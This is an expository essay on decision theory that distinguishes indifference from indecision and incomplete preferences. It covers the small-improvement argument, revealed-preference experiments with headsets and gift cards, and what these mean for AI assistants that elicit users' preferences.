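| ignorance (Dorr and colleagues) | she prefers one city or is indifferent, and doesn't know which | no, it is false |
| unresolved conflict (Levi) | several rankings remain and she has adopted none | yes |

The "yes" for Raz and Chang assumes that the traveller's preferences follow her judgements of value. Andersson and Herlitz describe an analysis by Wlodek Rabinowicz on which two options are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. A friend of hers who adores Gaudí might therefore have a settled preference for Barcelona, even though the trips are on a par.

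If the ignorance account is correct, the traveller already has a preference, and an assistant could in principle uncover it through careful questioning. On the other accounts, she has no definite preference to uncover. Vagueness seems the most natural description of her case, since her inclination towards Barcelona fades gradually as the price goes up. The student's case may be different, because he might refuse on principle to trade his mother's needs against anything.

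### Preferences that people form as they go

The woman with the wedding toast has nothing to weigh yet. Psychologists have studied how people respond when asked for a preference they may not have. In the 1970s Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of gambles, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the likelier prize but put a higher price on the other gamble. If they had been reporting a stored ranking, both questions should have produced the same order. Slovic and Lichtenstein took such results as evidence that people often construct a preference when they need one, by a method that depends on the question. People don't construct all their preferences, however. The traveller doesn't have to work out each time whether she minds a 6 a.m. flight.

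Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* that people often turn to an AI assistant while their goals are still abstract, and that the assistant treats the request as a complete description of what they want and makes decisions they have not yet reached. In their example, a user asks for a draft of an essay and gets a polished text for which the assistant has already chosen the structure, tone and content.

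Jo and colleagues describe three ways this goes wrong. In *premature execution*, the assistant carries out the task before the user has worked out what she wants. In *false satisfaction*, the result pleases her at the time but doesn't serve her longer-term goals. In *anchoring*, an early suggestion shapes her later thinking so strongly that she doesn't explore alternatives that might be better.

Jo and colleagues partly blame current training methods. Most methods that teach assistants to ask questions assume that the user has a fixed intention but hasn't fully stated it. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* criticises this for treating users like "rational oracles". Research on interface design more often assumes that people form their intentions while using a system, but its tools tend to work for only one kind of task. Jo and colleagues also tested two existing training methods on scenarios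 in writing, education and advice. CollabLLM, which trains models to collaborate over a whole conversation, often led to finished work too early. Star-Gate, which trains models to ask questions, tended to produce generic and sometimes unnecessary ones. These were qualitative comparisons on a few scenarios, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

Not all of their examples involve unformed preferences. They say some requests are vague because people know intuitively what they want but can't put it into words. These people already have a preference, and a good question or example would bring it out. One user in the paper asks for advice on being more productive when her real trouble is burnout. She has misunderstood her own situation, which is closer to not knowing a fact than to having an unformed preference.

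Their remedy is to match the help to the user's stage. The assistant would work out what kind of task it faces and how far the user has got, and then choose a suitable form of help. For the toast, it might begin by asking what the sisters have been through together, then suggest an outline, and write a full draft only once the user had chosen a direction. To decide whether to gather more context before responding, it would keep the following sum as low as possible:

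expected cost of an unsuitable response + λ × cost of gathering more context

The developer sets λ higher the more it matters to spare the user extra questions. Jo and colleagues admit that they don't know the right value, that it may differ between users, and that slowing people down for their own good can be paternalistic. For example, a woman who has to give her toast in ten minutes probably wants the draft rather than more questions.

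### Discovery and construction

A user *discovers* a preference if she would have arrived at it however the conversation went. The traveller with the heavy suitcase will want a lift as soon as anyone mentions lifts, however they phrase it. A user *constructs* a preference if she could have arrived at a different one if the assistant had asked other questions or shown her other examples. In practice the difference is a matter of degree. A user who would have ended up with a funny toast in nineteen out of twenty conversations has mostly discovered that she wanted one.

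When a user forms a preference by reacting to a draft, the assistant influences the result. Suppose its first draft of the toast opens with a story about the sisters' childhood dog, and the user likes it and builds the rest around it. If the draft had opened with a joke about the groom's cooking, she would have built on that and been just as pleased. The assistant's choice of opening therefore shaped the toast more than anything she wanted beforehand. If she had already been disposed to want a particular kind of toast, she would have lost some time on a poor first draft but noticed that it was wrong, whereas here she has no such disposition to check the draft against.

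This influence is difficult to measure. Jo and colleagues propose to measure anchoring by how closely the final product resembles the assistant's earlier suggestions. But the toast will resemble the first draft whether the draft steered the user or happened to be what she wanted. Their measure of premature execution multiplies three quantities: how firmly the assistant committed to a version, how unclear the user was at that point, and how much she had to revise afterwards. If she accepts the dog story without changing a word, the revision is zero, so the whole measure is zero. They would detect false satisfaction by a later drop in satisfaction, but a user who has grown fond of her toast shows no drop. A more direct test would be to randomly assign different first drafts to similar users and see whether their final toasts differ.

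In Baumann's extreme example, Simone will come to strongly prefer having a child if she has one, and strongly prefer being childless if she remains so. Her later contentment therefore can't show that she chose what she had wanted all along. Baumann concludes that there may be no answer to what would be best for her. A weekend in Lisbon changes a traveller far less, but coming home happy is still only weak evidence that she would have chosen Lisbon herself.

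### How a user comes to settle

The most familiar way to settle a preference is to deliberate. The traveller might imagine each weekend in detail, or remember that she has never regretted money spent on a trip. She may discover that architecture mattered more to her than she had realised, or she may decide how much weight to give it. An assistant might then expect her to give it the same weight next time. Williams, following Chang, thinks consistency requires this when a similar choice comes up again, but Broome thinks a person facing another difficult choice is not necessarily bound by how she resolved the last one. An assistant would do well to treat last year's decision as some evidence of what she wants now, without assuming that she will decide the same way.

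A user whose preference is unformed deliberates differently, because she first has to make her aim more specific. Sergio Tenenbaum thinks hard choices are hard because it is difficult to specify one's options and ends. In her reply to him, Chang locates the difficulty in the will. Tenenbaum's account seems right for the toast, where the user doesn't yet know what she is choosing between. Chang's fits the two cities better, because the traveller already knows the options.

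Chang's answer for people in the traveller's position is *commitment*. She argues that when the reasons for two options are on a par, a person can create a new reason by putting her will behind some feature of one of them. Someone torn between law and philosophy can commit herself to the financial security of a legal career, and may then have most reason to become a lawyer. She can also *drift*, for example by taking the path of least resistance, and Chang considers that rational as well. It is puzzling how an act of will could create a reason, and Broome notes that a person may still face options she can't rank even after making all her commitments. But if Chang is right, only the traveller can make the commitment, so an assistant can't make it for her by booking Barcelona and sending her a list of good reasons. At most she drifts into the trip, which is probably fine for a weekend.

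People also find ways to avoid settling their preferences. *Difficult Choices* (Ullmann-Margalit, 2007) lists escaping the decision, reducing it to an easier one, and relying on a strategy for how to decide. A traveller who says "Lisbon, then, it's cheaper" may have weighed savings against architecture, or she may have grown tired of the question and decided on price because it was the one consideration that was easy to compare.

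Examples help most when the preference is unformed, since people can often react to a draft before they can describe what they want. They are also the easiest way for an assistant to steer the result. A user who wants a toast can compare three rough openings in different styles, whereas a single polished draft gives her only one thing to accept or reject. Because the openings are unfinished, she also loses little by discarding them all. The assistant still sets the range she chooses from, so it helps to tell her that the toast could be quite unlike any of the three.

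## The small-improvement test

A user who is torn between two cities and a user who is indifferent between two rooms can both truthfully say they prefer neither. The *small-improvement test* is meant to tell them apart by making one option slightly better and asking again. If the two options were equally good, the user should now prefer the improved one.

### Two cities and two rooms

Suppose the weekend in Lisbon costs 500 euros and the weekend in Barcelona 620. The traveller prefers neither. Her assistant then asks her to imagine that the same Lisbon trip costs 480 euros. She would of course rather pay 480 than 500, but she still can't choose between Lisbon and Barcelona. Write L500 and L480 for the two versions of the Lisbon trip and B for Barcelona. She has now told the assistant that:

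- she prefers neither L500 nor B;
- L480 ≻ L500;
- she doesn't prefer L480 to B.

If L500 and B were equally good to her, L480 would be better than B, because it is better than L500. But she doesn't prefer L480 to B, so L500 and B can't be equally good to her. Since she also doesn't prefer L500 to B or B to L500, her ranking has a gap.

The argument relies on a principle that Thomas Raleigh calls *P.I. transitivity*, short for "preferred-indifferent". Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, states it as follows:

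if x ≻ y and y ~ z, then x ≻ z

The principle follows from the transitivity of ≽. If x ≻ y and y ~ z, then x ≽ y and y ≽ z, so x ≽ z. If z ≽ x were also true, then y ≽ z and z ≽ x would give y ≽ x, which contradicts x ≻ y. So x ≻ z.

Michael Messerli and Kevin Reuter claim that the argument doesn't need transitivity. They write "x = y" for "x and y are equally good" and then replace x with y by the ordinary rules of logic. But those rules allow the replacement only if x and y are the same thing, and Lisbon and Barcelona are not. As Raleigh points out, the claim that equally good options can replace each other is a substantial assumption about preference, and P.I. transitivity follows from it.

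The two identical hotel rooms cost 90 euros a night each, and the traveller prefers neither. If the hotel takes 20 euros off room 214, she picks it at once, as she should if the rooms were equally good.

Her answer shows only that any difference between the rooms is worth less than 20 euros to her, not that she values them equally. A passenger who values an aisle seat at 50 cents more than a window seat would also take the window seat if it were 20 euros cheaper. So the test can give strong evidence against equality, but only weaker evidence for it. This hardly matters with identical rooms, because nobody expected a difference.

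Varying the price further shows the range in which the traveller prefers neither city. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) describes a similar arrangement by John Broome, who holds one option fixed and lines up better and worse versions of the other. With Barcelona fixed at 620 euros, the traveller would choose Lisbon if it cost less than 420 and Barcelona if Lisbon cost more than 580. She prefers neither in the 160-euro range between. If she ranked the cities the way she ranks the rooms, she would prefer neither at just one price for Lisbon.

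### Where the test came from

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics* (first published in 1954), used a small bonus for a different purpose. He wanted to define preference by what a person would decide. But a person may choose one of two options while regarding them as equivalent, and then her decision doesn't indicate a preference. Savage suggested adding an arbitrarily small bonus to one option, since an indifferent person would presumably take whichever had the bonus. He admitted that this begs the question to some extent, because the tester has to know what counts as a small bonus. He was even less satisfied with asking the person whether she had decided haphazardly or from a definite feeling of preference. He thought it very important that preference be determined by decisions rather than by answers to introspective questions.

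In this passage, Savage mentions the difficulty of distinguishing indifference from *preference*. He assumed completeness, so he had no third possibility to consider. If the traveller chose Barcelona and still chose it after Lisbon became 20 euros cheaper, by his test she would count as preferring Barcelona, even if she was torn both times.

A few pages later he considers allowing some options to be incomparable. He writes that this would seem to express "introspective sensations of indecision or vacillation", which people may be reluctant to identify with indifference. He guesses that the idea would prove a blind alley, but adds that only an enthusiastic exploration could shed real light on it. *Constructive Decision Theory* treats the two passages as one when it credits him with discussing how hard it is to distinguish indifference from incompleteness. He noticed the feeling of indecision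 but didn't propose a test for it.

In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory and doubted that rationality requires it. Lederman (2023) quotes him in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* and lists theories from several decades that do without the axiom.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Duncan Luce presented a version of the small-improvement argument in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. In 1974 the philosopher Ronald de Sousa described a woman who must choose between her virtue and $1,000. She seems indifferent, even when the offer rises to $1,500, though she would certainly rather have $1,500 than $1,000. In the passage Raleigh quotes, de Sousa says he would prefer to call her alternatives incomparable.

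Joseph Raz applied the argument in 1986 to a person who could become a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one. Derek Parfit imagined a poet and a novelist competing for a literary prize, where neither is a worse candidate than the other. A second poet, slightly better than the first, need not be better than the novelist.

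Chang, who named the argument, applies it in *Hard Choices* to lemon sorbet and apple pie. A dollop of whipped cream improves the pie, but the improved pie may still not taste better than the sorbet.

Raz concluded that such options are incomparable, Parfit that they are "roughly equal", and Chang that they are on a par. The test can't show which view is right, because it only rules out equality.

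Chang also insists that the improvement count in the respect in which the person is comparing the options, a condition that earlier versions tended to neglect. If the traveller's employer is paying and she is comparing the trips only by how much she would enjoy them, taking 20 euros off the Lisbon trip doesn't improve it. We would then learn nothing about how the cities compare from her failure to respond to the discount.

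### Small discounts and uncertain users

An indifferent traveller might ignore a one-cent discount because she doesn't notice it or can't be bothered with it. Chang answers this by making the improvement bigger, say with a second dollop of cream and an extra pinch of cinnamon, until the pie is definitely tastier.

Lederman notes that most people who accept incomplete preferences also think a large enough improvement in one option will usually make it the preferred one. With a 400-euro discount, the traveller picks Lisbon. So the discount has to be large enough to matter to her but too small to make her prefer Lisbon, and the assistant doesn't know how large a discount that would take. It could raise the discount in steps. If 5 euros makes no difference, that shows little, but if 50 makes none either, it becomes hard to believe that she found the trips exactly equal.

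A stronger version of the objection is that people compare cities much less precisely than prices. The traveller sees at once that 480 is less than 500, but her estimate of what a weekend in Barcelona is worth to her might be off by 50 euros either way. A 20-euro discount could then fail to decide her preference even if the trips were equally good.

Donald Regan, whose view Raleigh reports, goes further. He thinks a fully rational person would never be justified in judging that the improved option is still not better. She should say only that she is uncertain how the two compare.

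Chang has two replies. The first is that people have authority over some comparisons, such as which of two pains is worse or which dessert tastes better. The second is that a person doesn't need to *know* how the options compare, only to be confident enough given what is at stake. A woman on her way to work who is fairly sure she turned off the kitchen lights has no reason to go back and check, but she would need to be far surer that she hadn't left her baby in a parked car. Chang thinks people can be confident enough that neither of two options is better and that they aren't equally good.

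The reply about authority is convincing for desserts but less so for the traveller, who hasn't tried either weekend. She has to predict how much she would enjoy Gaudí's buildings, and she could be wrong. But this uncertainty doesn't explain her answers. If she had weighed the chances and judged the two trips equally good bets, 20 euros off Lisbon would make it the better bet and she should take it. If the discount doesn't decide the matter, she hasn't judged the bets equal.

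Her answers are easier to explain if she is unsure of her own ranking. Dorr and colleagues hold that apparent gaps in a ranking are only ignorance of it. On that view, she might prefer Barcelona at both prices without being able to tell, or she might have been exactly indifferent at 500 euros and failed to notice that she preferred Lisbon after the discount. The test therefore rules out equality only if she would notice a new preference, and she might not notice one created by a 20-euro discount. If she still notices no preference when Lisbon is 70 euros cheaper, a gap in her ranking is much more likely than an overlooked preference of that size.

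### Running the argument backwards

Raleigh shows that someone can accept everything the traveller says and draw the opposite conclusion. If her preferences are complete, she must be indifferent between L500 and B, because she prefers neither to the other. She also prefers L480 to L500 but not to B, so P.I. transitivity would be false.

The traveller's answers can't satisfy both completeness and transitivity, but the test alone doesn't show which one to give up. Messerli and Reuter surveyed ordinary people about hard comparisons. Chang cites their survey as evidence that people make the judgements the argument needs, whereas Raleigh takes it to suggest that most people would violate transitivity.

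There are serious reasons to doubt transitivity. Armstrong (1951), in *Utility and the theory of welfare*, argued that a person may be indifferent between each pair of neighbours in a series but clearly prefer the first item to the last, as with the cups of coffee that differ by a grain of sugar. Raleigh also mentions cases in which different features matter in different comparisons, and the traveller could easily be one of them. The 20 euros is the only difference when she compares two prices for the same trip, but she hardly considers it when she compares Lisbon with Barcelona, because she is thinking about architecture.

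Raleigh notes two weaknesses in the usual defence of transitivity, which is that people who violate it can lose money like the stamp collector. A person who foresees the losses may be able to refuse the trades, and the defence assumes completeness, so it can't show that completeness is the axiom to drop. He leans weakly towards keeping transitivity, but thinks the small-improvement argument doesn't support that choice.

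That is a fair criticism of the test as an argument against completeness. It matters less to an assistant, which only needs to know whether it can treat the two trips as interchangeable. Suppose the traveller really is indifferent between Barcelona and Lisbon at either price, and has booked Lisbon at 480 euros. Her assistant swaps it for Barcelona, then swaps Barcelona for Lisbon at 500. Neither swap went against her preferences, but she now has the same weekend for 20 euros more. No series of swaps between the two identical rooms could leave her worse off like this. So the assistant can safely exchange the rooms freely, but not the cities, even if she is indifferent in both cases.

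Vagueness is another possible explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several philosophers think the test's result is consistent with one trip being better or the two being equal, with no definite fact about which. Suppose it is acceptable to value Barcelona at anything from 40 to 200 euros more than Lisbon. When Lisbon costs 500, Barcelona is better if the figure is above 120, Lisbon is better if it is below 120, and the trips are equal if it is exactly 120. When Lisbon costs 480, the threshold is 140. Both thresholds fall within the acceptable range, so neither trip is definitely better at either price, and the traveller can't choose.

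On this account, the test does not show that the trips are definitely unequal, since they are equal at one acceptable figure. But equality at one figure out of so many is a poor reason to treat them as equal, and an assistant should still not book as though any choice would do.

### What the answers say about a request

Suppose each of the following users first says that she prefers neither trip to the other. The assistant then takes 20 euros off the price of the Lisbon trip and asks again.

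| The user's state | Likely answer after the discount |
|---|---|
| ranks the trips as equally good | Lisbon |
| prefers Barcelona by 5 euros but hasn't noticed | Lisbon |
| is torn between savings and architecture | neither |
| knows too little about the trips to compare them | often neither |
| thinks the discount applies to both trips | neither |

The test separates most users who find the trips equally good from most who don't, but it doesn't show why a user has no preference. *Constructive Decision Theory* lists several reasons a comparison may stay unresolved, including unclear properties of the options, lack of time and an incomplete list of what is on offer. More information would help some of these users, but not one who is torn between the trips.

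The test can give the wrong result if the user misunderstands what changed. The user who thinks that both trips have become cheaper may be indifferent between them and still say "neither", because as far as she knows, neither trip has gained an advantage over the other. An assistant that took her answer at face value would wrongly conclude that she was torn.

The question can also change the user's state. If the assistant asks the traveller with the heavy suitcase whether she would accept a hotel without a lift for 20 euros less, her answer helps it book the hotel but is weak evidence of what she meant when she left lifts out of her request.

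### Using the test in conversation

An assistant has to decide how big an improvement to suggest, and 20 euros may be trivial to one traveller and a day's food to another. The traveller's budget is a partial guide, but the right size also depends on how precisely she can compare the options and how wide the gap is, and the assistant usually knows neither.

Many details have no price. Suppose the woman writing a toast for her sister's wedding has one funny draft and one sentimental one, and prefers neither. The assistant could cut a weak joke from the funny draft, if she agrees that this improves it. Making the funny draft warmer instead may improve it but also make it more like the sentimental one, so she would no longer be comparing the same two kinds of toast.

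Offering her a five-euro voucher for using the funny draft would be worse. She might find the drafts equally good and still refuse to let five euros affect what she says at her sister's wedding. The assistant would then wrongly conclude that she didn't find them equally good. Chang's condition guards against this mistake, since the voucher doesn't make the toast better.

The test also takes effort to answer. Each pair of options needs at least two questions, one before the improvement and one after. Five cities make ten pairs, so testing them all would take at least twenty questions, many about hypothetical prices. A user may mistake one of these prices for a real offer. Asking "If Lisbon were 20 euros cheaper, would that settle it?" avoids the misunderstanding and is a natural question about two cities.

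Even then, a "yes" is ambiguous, because a torn traveller who is tired of the question may use the discount as an excuse to stop thinking about it. She might accept a discount on Barcelona just as gladly, so switching the offer wouldn't reveal that she is torn.

For most details the test isn't worth the trouble. An assistant can guess that identical rooms are interchangeable, and it is usually simpler to ask the traveller which city she wants to visit. The test is more useful when she has already said she has no preference and the assistant is about to make a booking she can't cancel. It is then worth asking one more question to find out whether she would be equally happy with either city or hasn't made up her mind.

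## Telling indifference from indecision in choice experiments

The small-improvement test relies on what a traveller says about imaginary prices. Economists usually trust choices with real consequences more, and since the 2000s several have asked whether choices alone can show that a person's ranking has a gap. They call such a gap *indecisiveness* and the set of options on offer a *menu*.

### What one choice leaves open

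A traveller who books Lisbon at 500 euros when Barcelona costs 620 may prefer Lisbon, but she may also be indifferent or undecided. Danan (2005) points out in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that choices reveal preferences in a straightforward way only if we assume preferences are complete. If hers may be incomplete, her booking shows at most that she doesn't prefer Barcelona.

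If she books Barcelona next time at the same prices, she probably has no firm preference for either city. But an indifferent traveller and a torn one might both alternate, so watching her choose repeatedly between the same two trips wouldn't show which she is. An observer needs to see her choose from different menus that have some options in common.

### A third option

If a traveller is indifferent between two trips, each should do equally well against any third trip. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that an observer may therefore be able to tell indifference from indecision by replacing one trip with the other in a menu and checking whether anything changes.

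Lisbon at 480 euros makes a good third trip. The table shows which trips two travellers would be willing to book. L500 and L480 are the two versions of the Lisbon trip, and B is Barcelona.

| Menu | Traveller who ranks L500 and B as equal | Traveller who is torn between the cities |
|---|---|---|
| L500, B | either | either |
| L500, L480 | L480 | L480 |
| L480, B | L480 | either |
| L500, L480, B | L480 | L480 or B |

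Only the last two menus separate the travellers. When L480 is on offer, the torn traveller never books L500 but sometimes books B, so L500 and B aren't interchangeable for her. This is the small-improvement test applied to bookings instead of answers.

Her bookings violate the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, a standard condition for consistent choice. Eliaz and Ok replace it with a weaker one, and Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, state both. Write C(S) for the options that a person is willing to take from menu S, and say that x *holds up against* y if she is willing to take x from some menu that contains y. An option x in S must then belong to C(S):

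- under the weak axiom, if x holds up against *at least one* option in C(S);
- under Eliaz and Ok's axiom, if x holds up against *every* option in C(S).

The torn traveller is willing to take L500 from a menu that includes B, and she is willing to take B from the full menu. The weak axiom therefore requires her to be willing to take L500 from the full menu too, and she isn't. Eliaz and Ok's axiom would require this only if she were also willing to take L500 when L480 is available, which she never is. She is consistent by their standard, because she rejects a trip only when she prefers another one on the menu.

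The method works only with a suitable third option. If that option had been a weekend in Paris that both travellers like less than the other trips, neither would ever book it, and their choices would not distinguish Lisbon from Barcelona. Eliaz and Ok therefore assume that preferences are *regular*, which means roughly that for any two options a person can't rank, there is a third that compares differently with each of them. Under this assumption, a torn traveller choosing only among Lisbon, Barcelona and Paris would count as indifferent.

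Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, objects that the distinction is not robust. On Eliaz and Ok's model, any choices that an indifferent person might make could also be made by someone who is torn between the same options and takes any of them. That seems right, so if preferences are transitive, the pattern in the table can show that someone isn't indifferent, but no pattern of this kind can show that she is.

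### Repeated choices and trades

An observer can see which trip a traveller booked, but not whether she would have been willing to book the other. Ok and Tserenjigmid therefore ask what an observer can learn when a person's choices from the same menu vary. In one of their examples, adapted to the two cities, she takes Barcelona half the time when the alternative is L480 and half the time when it is L500, but she always takes L480 over L500. By the small-improvement argument, she can't be choosing at random among equally good trips. The more reasonable conclusion is that she can't compare the cities.

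The test depends only on whether a person ever takes an option, not how often, so a few stray choices can change the result. Someone who takes one trip 99 times out of 100 still counts as indifferent, though the hundredth choice was more plausibly a mistake or a passing mood. Mistakes can also hide a gap. If the torn traveller once booked L500 by accident from each of the two menus that also contain L480, all her choices would fit indifference among the three trips.

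Choices can also vary because of what Ok and Tserenjigmid call *experimentation*. A person with a complete ranking may usually take what she likes best and occasionally try something else. A diner who orders the fish nine times and the lamb once may be neither indifferent nor torn. Ok and Tserenjigmid describe their conditions as necessary but not sufficient, so someone who fails the test for indifference has some other reason for varying her choices, but someone who passes it is not necessarily indifferent.

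The economist Michael Mandler proposed a criterion based on trades, which Gerasimou (2015) summarises in *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*. A person makes a series of swaps without strictly preferring either option in any of them. If she ends up with something strictly better or worse than what she started with, she must have been indecisive about at least one swap. A traveller who goes from L480 to B and from B to L500 meets this condition. The criterion doesn't show which swap she was indecisive about, and a series that leaves her no better or worse off is compatible with indifference throughout.

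Another sign of indecision, described in Mandler's *Economics without Preferences* (2025), is that people give up some of one good only for a large amount of another. A torn traveller may want 100 euros to swap a Lisbon ticket for a Barcelona one, and the same amount to swap a Barcelona ticket for a Lisbon one. An indifferent traveller would make either swap for a few euros. But people often ask more for something they own than they would have paid for it, even when they know what it is worth to them. Experiments have produced mixed results on whether unclear preferences contribute much to this gap.

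### Postponing the choice

The economist Thomas Schelling once went to a bookshop to buy an encyclopedia and found two attractive ones. He couldn't decide between them and left with neither, though he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one there. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) quote the story in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*.

In Gerasimou's model of such behaviour, a person takes an option only if she ranks it at least as high as everything else on the menu, and otherwise she postpones the choice. If she is indifferent between x and y and both are on offer, she is willing to take either one whenever she is willing to take the other. If she can't compare them, she never takes either while both are on offer. The model therefore separates indifference from indecision by whether she chooses or postpones, without assuming that her preferences are regular.

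People may also postpone because they dislike everything on offer or because the menu is too complicated. Gerasimou excludes dislike by requiring that the person, like Schelling, would take each option if it were the only one. The model describes only people who wait when they are torn, so someone who is torn but takes Lisbon anyway will look as if she preferred it.

Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer tested whether people would give up money to postpone a choice. As Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe the experiment, subjects could commit to a lottery or to a sum of cash, each with a small bonus, or forgo the bonus and choose between them a week later. An indifferent person should commit, because the lottery with a bonus is better than either the plain lottery or the plain cash. Danan and Ziegelmeyer therefore counted a subject as indecisive if she preferred the open choice to both commitments.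 Ok and Tserenjigmid cite the experiment among those that document incomplete preferences. But a person's mood or finances can change in a week, so someone with a complete ranking today might pay to keep the choice open in case her ranking changes.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues ran two experiments at the University of St Andrews, in 2013–14 and 2018, with five headsets that cost about the same but had different strengths. Each subject saw all 26 menus of two or more headsets. One group had to choose every time, while the other could select "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the computer drew one menu for each subject, who then made a final choice from it. One subject in four won the chosen headset. Winners who had postponed at that menu lost £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second, while those who changed their minds lost £4 and £6.

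After exclusions, 128 people were in the group that had to choose and 154 in the group that could postpone. In the second group, 54 people (35%) postponed at least once, and on average they did so at nearly half of the menus. The second group chose more consistently, with 71% never contradicting themselves, compared with 57% of the first group. A person contradicted themselves if, for example, they took one headset over another from one menu and did the reverse from a different menu.

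Part of that gap is automatic, because people who postpone make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues simulated random choices from the same menus and subtracted the share that were consistent by chance. This left a much smaller gap, 61% against 57%.

Their personality questionnaire provides better evidence that indecision played a part. Among people who had to choose, 70% of the most decisive third were fully consistent, but only 47% of the least decisive third were. Among those who could postpone, 78% of the least decisive third were consistent. Among the people who postponed, Gerasimou's model also described about four fifths better than a model with complete preferences, and it fitted 30% perfectly.

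The results gave less support to two other explanations, that subjects postponed to get information and that too many options put them off. Subjects could try the headsets on before their final choice in the first experiment but not in the second, yet they postponed about as often in both. (Postponing cost less in the second, which makes the comparison less clean.) They also didn't postpone more when the menu was longer.

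However, people sometimes postponed for reasons other than difficulty in comparing headsets. The first experiment included menus with a single headset, and 58 people postponed at one or more of those even though they could gain nothing by it. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded them, which left 86 people in the group that could postpone. An observer who had seen only menus with several headsets could not have identified those 58 people.

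Among people who had to choose, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu, although they got no new information. Some of them may have been working out what they liked by choosing, in which case their early choices were poor evidence of a preference.

### Fifty menus of gift cards

In the headset experiments, subjects could take only one item from a menu, so an indifferent person had to pick one. In Gerasimou's gift-card study, published in final form in 2026, subjects could select as many items as they liked from each menu. The items were six pairs of £10 gift cards for supermarkets, coffee shops, a bookshop and restaurants near the university. Each subject saw 50 menus of two, three or four pairs. Of the 273 subjects in the analysis, 138 had to select at least one pair from every menu, and the other 135 could postpone the choice.

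The payments gave subjects a reason to answer carefully. Each received one pair of cards from a randomly drawn menu, plus £2.40. A subject who had selected everything on that menu got a random pair, which would make no difference to an indifferent person but could leave anyone else with a pair she likes less. If she had selected only some of the pairs, she could choose one of them at the end, or give up half the money to take a different one. Postponing cost her 30p. Nobody could leave in the first 50 minutes, so rushing saved no time.

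For menus of two, the answers and average response times were as follows.

| Answer | People who had to choose | People who could postpone |
|---|---|---|
| selected one pair | 84% (5.8 seconds) | 75% (6.0 seconds) |
| selected both pairs | 16% (7.6 seconds) | 14% (7.9 seconds) |
| postponed | not possible | 12% (6.2 seconds) |

In the group that could postpone the choice, 12% did so, while single selections were about 9 percentage points lower and double selections about 3 points lower than in the other group. If the two groups were otherwise alike, this suggests that most people who would have liked to wait named one pair when they had to answer, which looks exactly like a preference, and a few selected both, which looks like indifference.

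Gerasimou then compared each person's 50 answers with every possible ranking of the six items under three models. In the first, preferences are complete. In the second, they are incomplete and the person selects each option unless she prefers another to it, as Eliaz and Ok assume. In the third, they are incomplete and she postpones unless some option is at least as good as all the others. A partly correct selection counted as a partial mistake, and Gerasimou treated a person as well explained if her mistakes added up to no more than five. None of 10,000 simulated subjects who answered at random came close to meeting this standard.

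In Gerasimou's summary of the final version (2026), the three models together explain about 55% of the subjects well. Complete preferences fit best for 33% of all subjects and incomplete preferences for 22%. Among the 135 people who could postpone, the third model did best, with 37. Thirty of those 37 were indifferent between some pairs of cards and indecisive about others.

Indifference and indecision both occurred in the same person, on the same afternoon, about the same few goods. An assistant therefore can't just sort its users into easy-going and indecisive people. It has to consider each detail separately.

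The classifications were not very stable, however. Gerasimou repeated the analysis on the first and second halves of each person's answers. Among the 74 people who could postpone and whose choices were well explained by a model, only 15 had the same best-fitting model in both halves and overall. Another 17 moved from incomplete preferences in the first half to complete ones in the second, and 8 went the other way. Some of this movement is probably noise, because each half contains only 25 of the 50 answers. But more people moved towards complete preferences than away from them, which would be expected if they were settling their preferences during the session.

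### Letting a coin decide

An indifferent person has no reason to refuse a free coin toss, but a torn person may also accept one, if only to be done with the decision. Accepting the toss therefore doesn't show which state the person is in.

Paying for a coin toss is more informative. If two options are equally good, a coin toss between them is worth no more than either, so an indifferent person shouldn't spend anything on it. Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva asked people the same questions several times and found that they often changed their answers, and that some would pay a little for a random choice. Paying rules out plain indifference, but it doesn't show that people are torn, because they may enjoy leaving things to chance or want to hedge.

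Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl offered people a choice between a bet with known odds, a bet with unknown odds for the same prizes, and a random draw between the two. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that half of the subjects chose the random draw more than once, which models of complete preferences can't explain in that series of questions. In a second experiment, about half of these repeated randomisers were never willing to pay for the draw, and about a third always were. Cettolin and Riedl take the first group to have incomplete preferences and the second to like randomising for its own sake. One would expect both an indifferent person and many undecided people to refuse to pay, so only the repeated choice of the draw across different questions was evidence against indifference.

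Later studies seem to disagree about how often a random choice indicates incomplete preferences. *Difficult Decisions*, by Yoram Halevy, David Walker-Jones and Lanny Zrill, set limits on what a person with complete preferences could choose, and treated choices outside those limits as evidence that she couldn't rank the options. Such choices were associated with deliberate randomising. Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* tested why people mix options, and found that incomplete preferences explained only a small share of cases. Random variation in choice explained most of them better. Both findings can be true, because people who can't rank the options may usually randomise and still be a minority of those who do. An assistant that sees a user choose at random needs to know how large that minority is, and Adeney's result suggests that it is small.

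Whether people declare indifference can also depend on how they view the coin toss that would decide for them. In *The random thickness of indifference*, Duffy and Smith (2024) asked people which of two lines was longer, and in one version let them declare indifference and leave the choice to a coin toss. People did this more often if they disliked risk or thought the toss would go their way. The task had a right answer, so it didn't test preferences, but a user could easily say "flip a coin" for the same reasons.

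### Hesitation

People tend to answer quickly when they clearly prefer one option. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows that response times can therefore help recover a person's preferences when her choices vary at random. A slow answer suggests that she had no clear preference, but it doesn't indicate whether she was indifferent or undecided.

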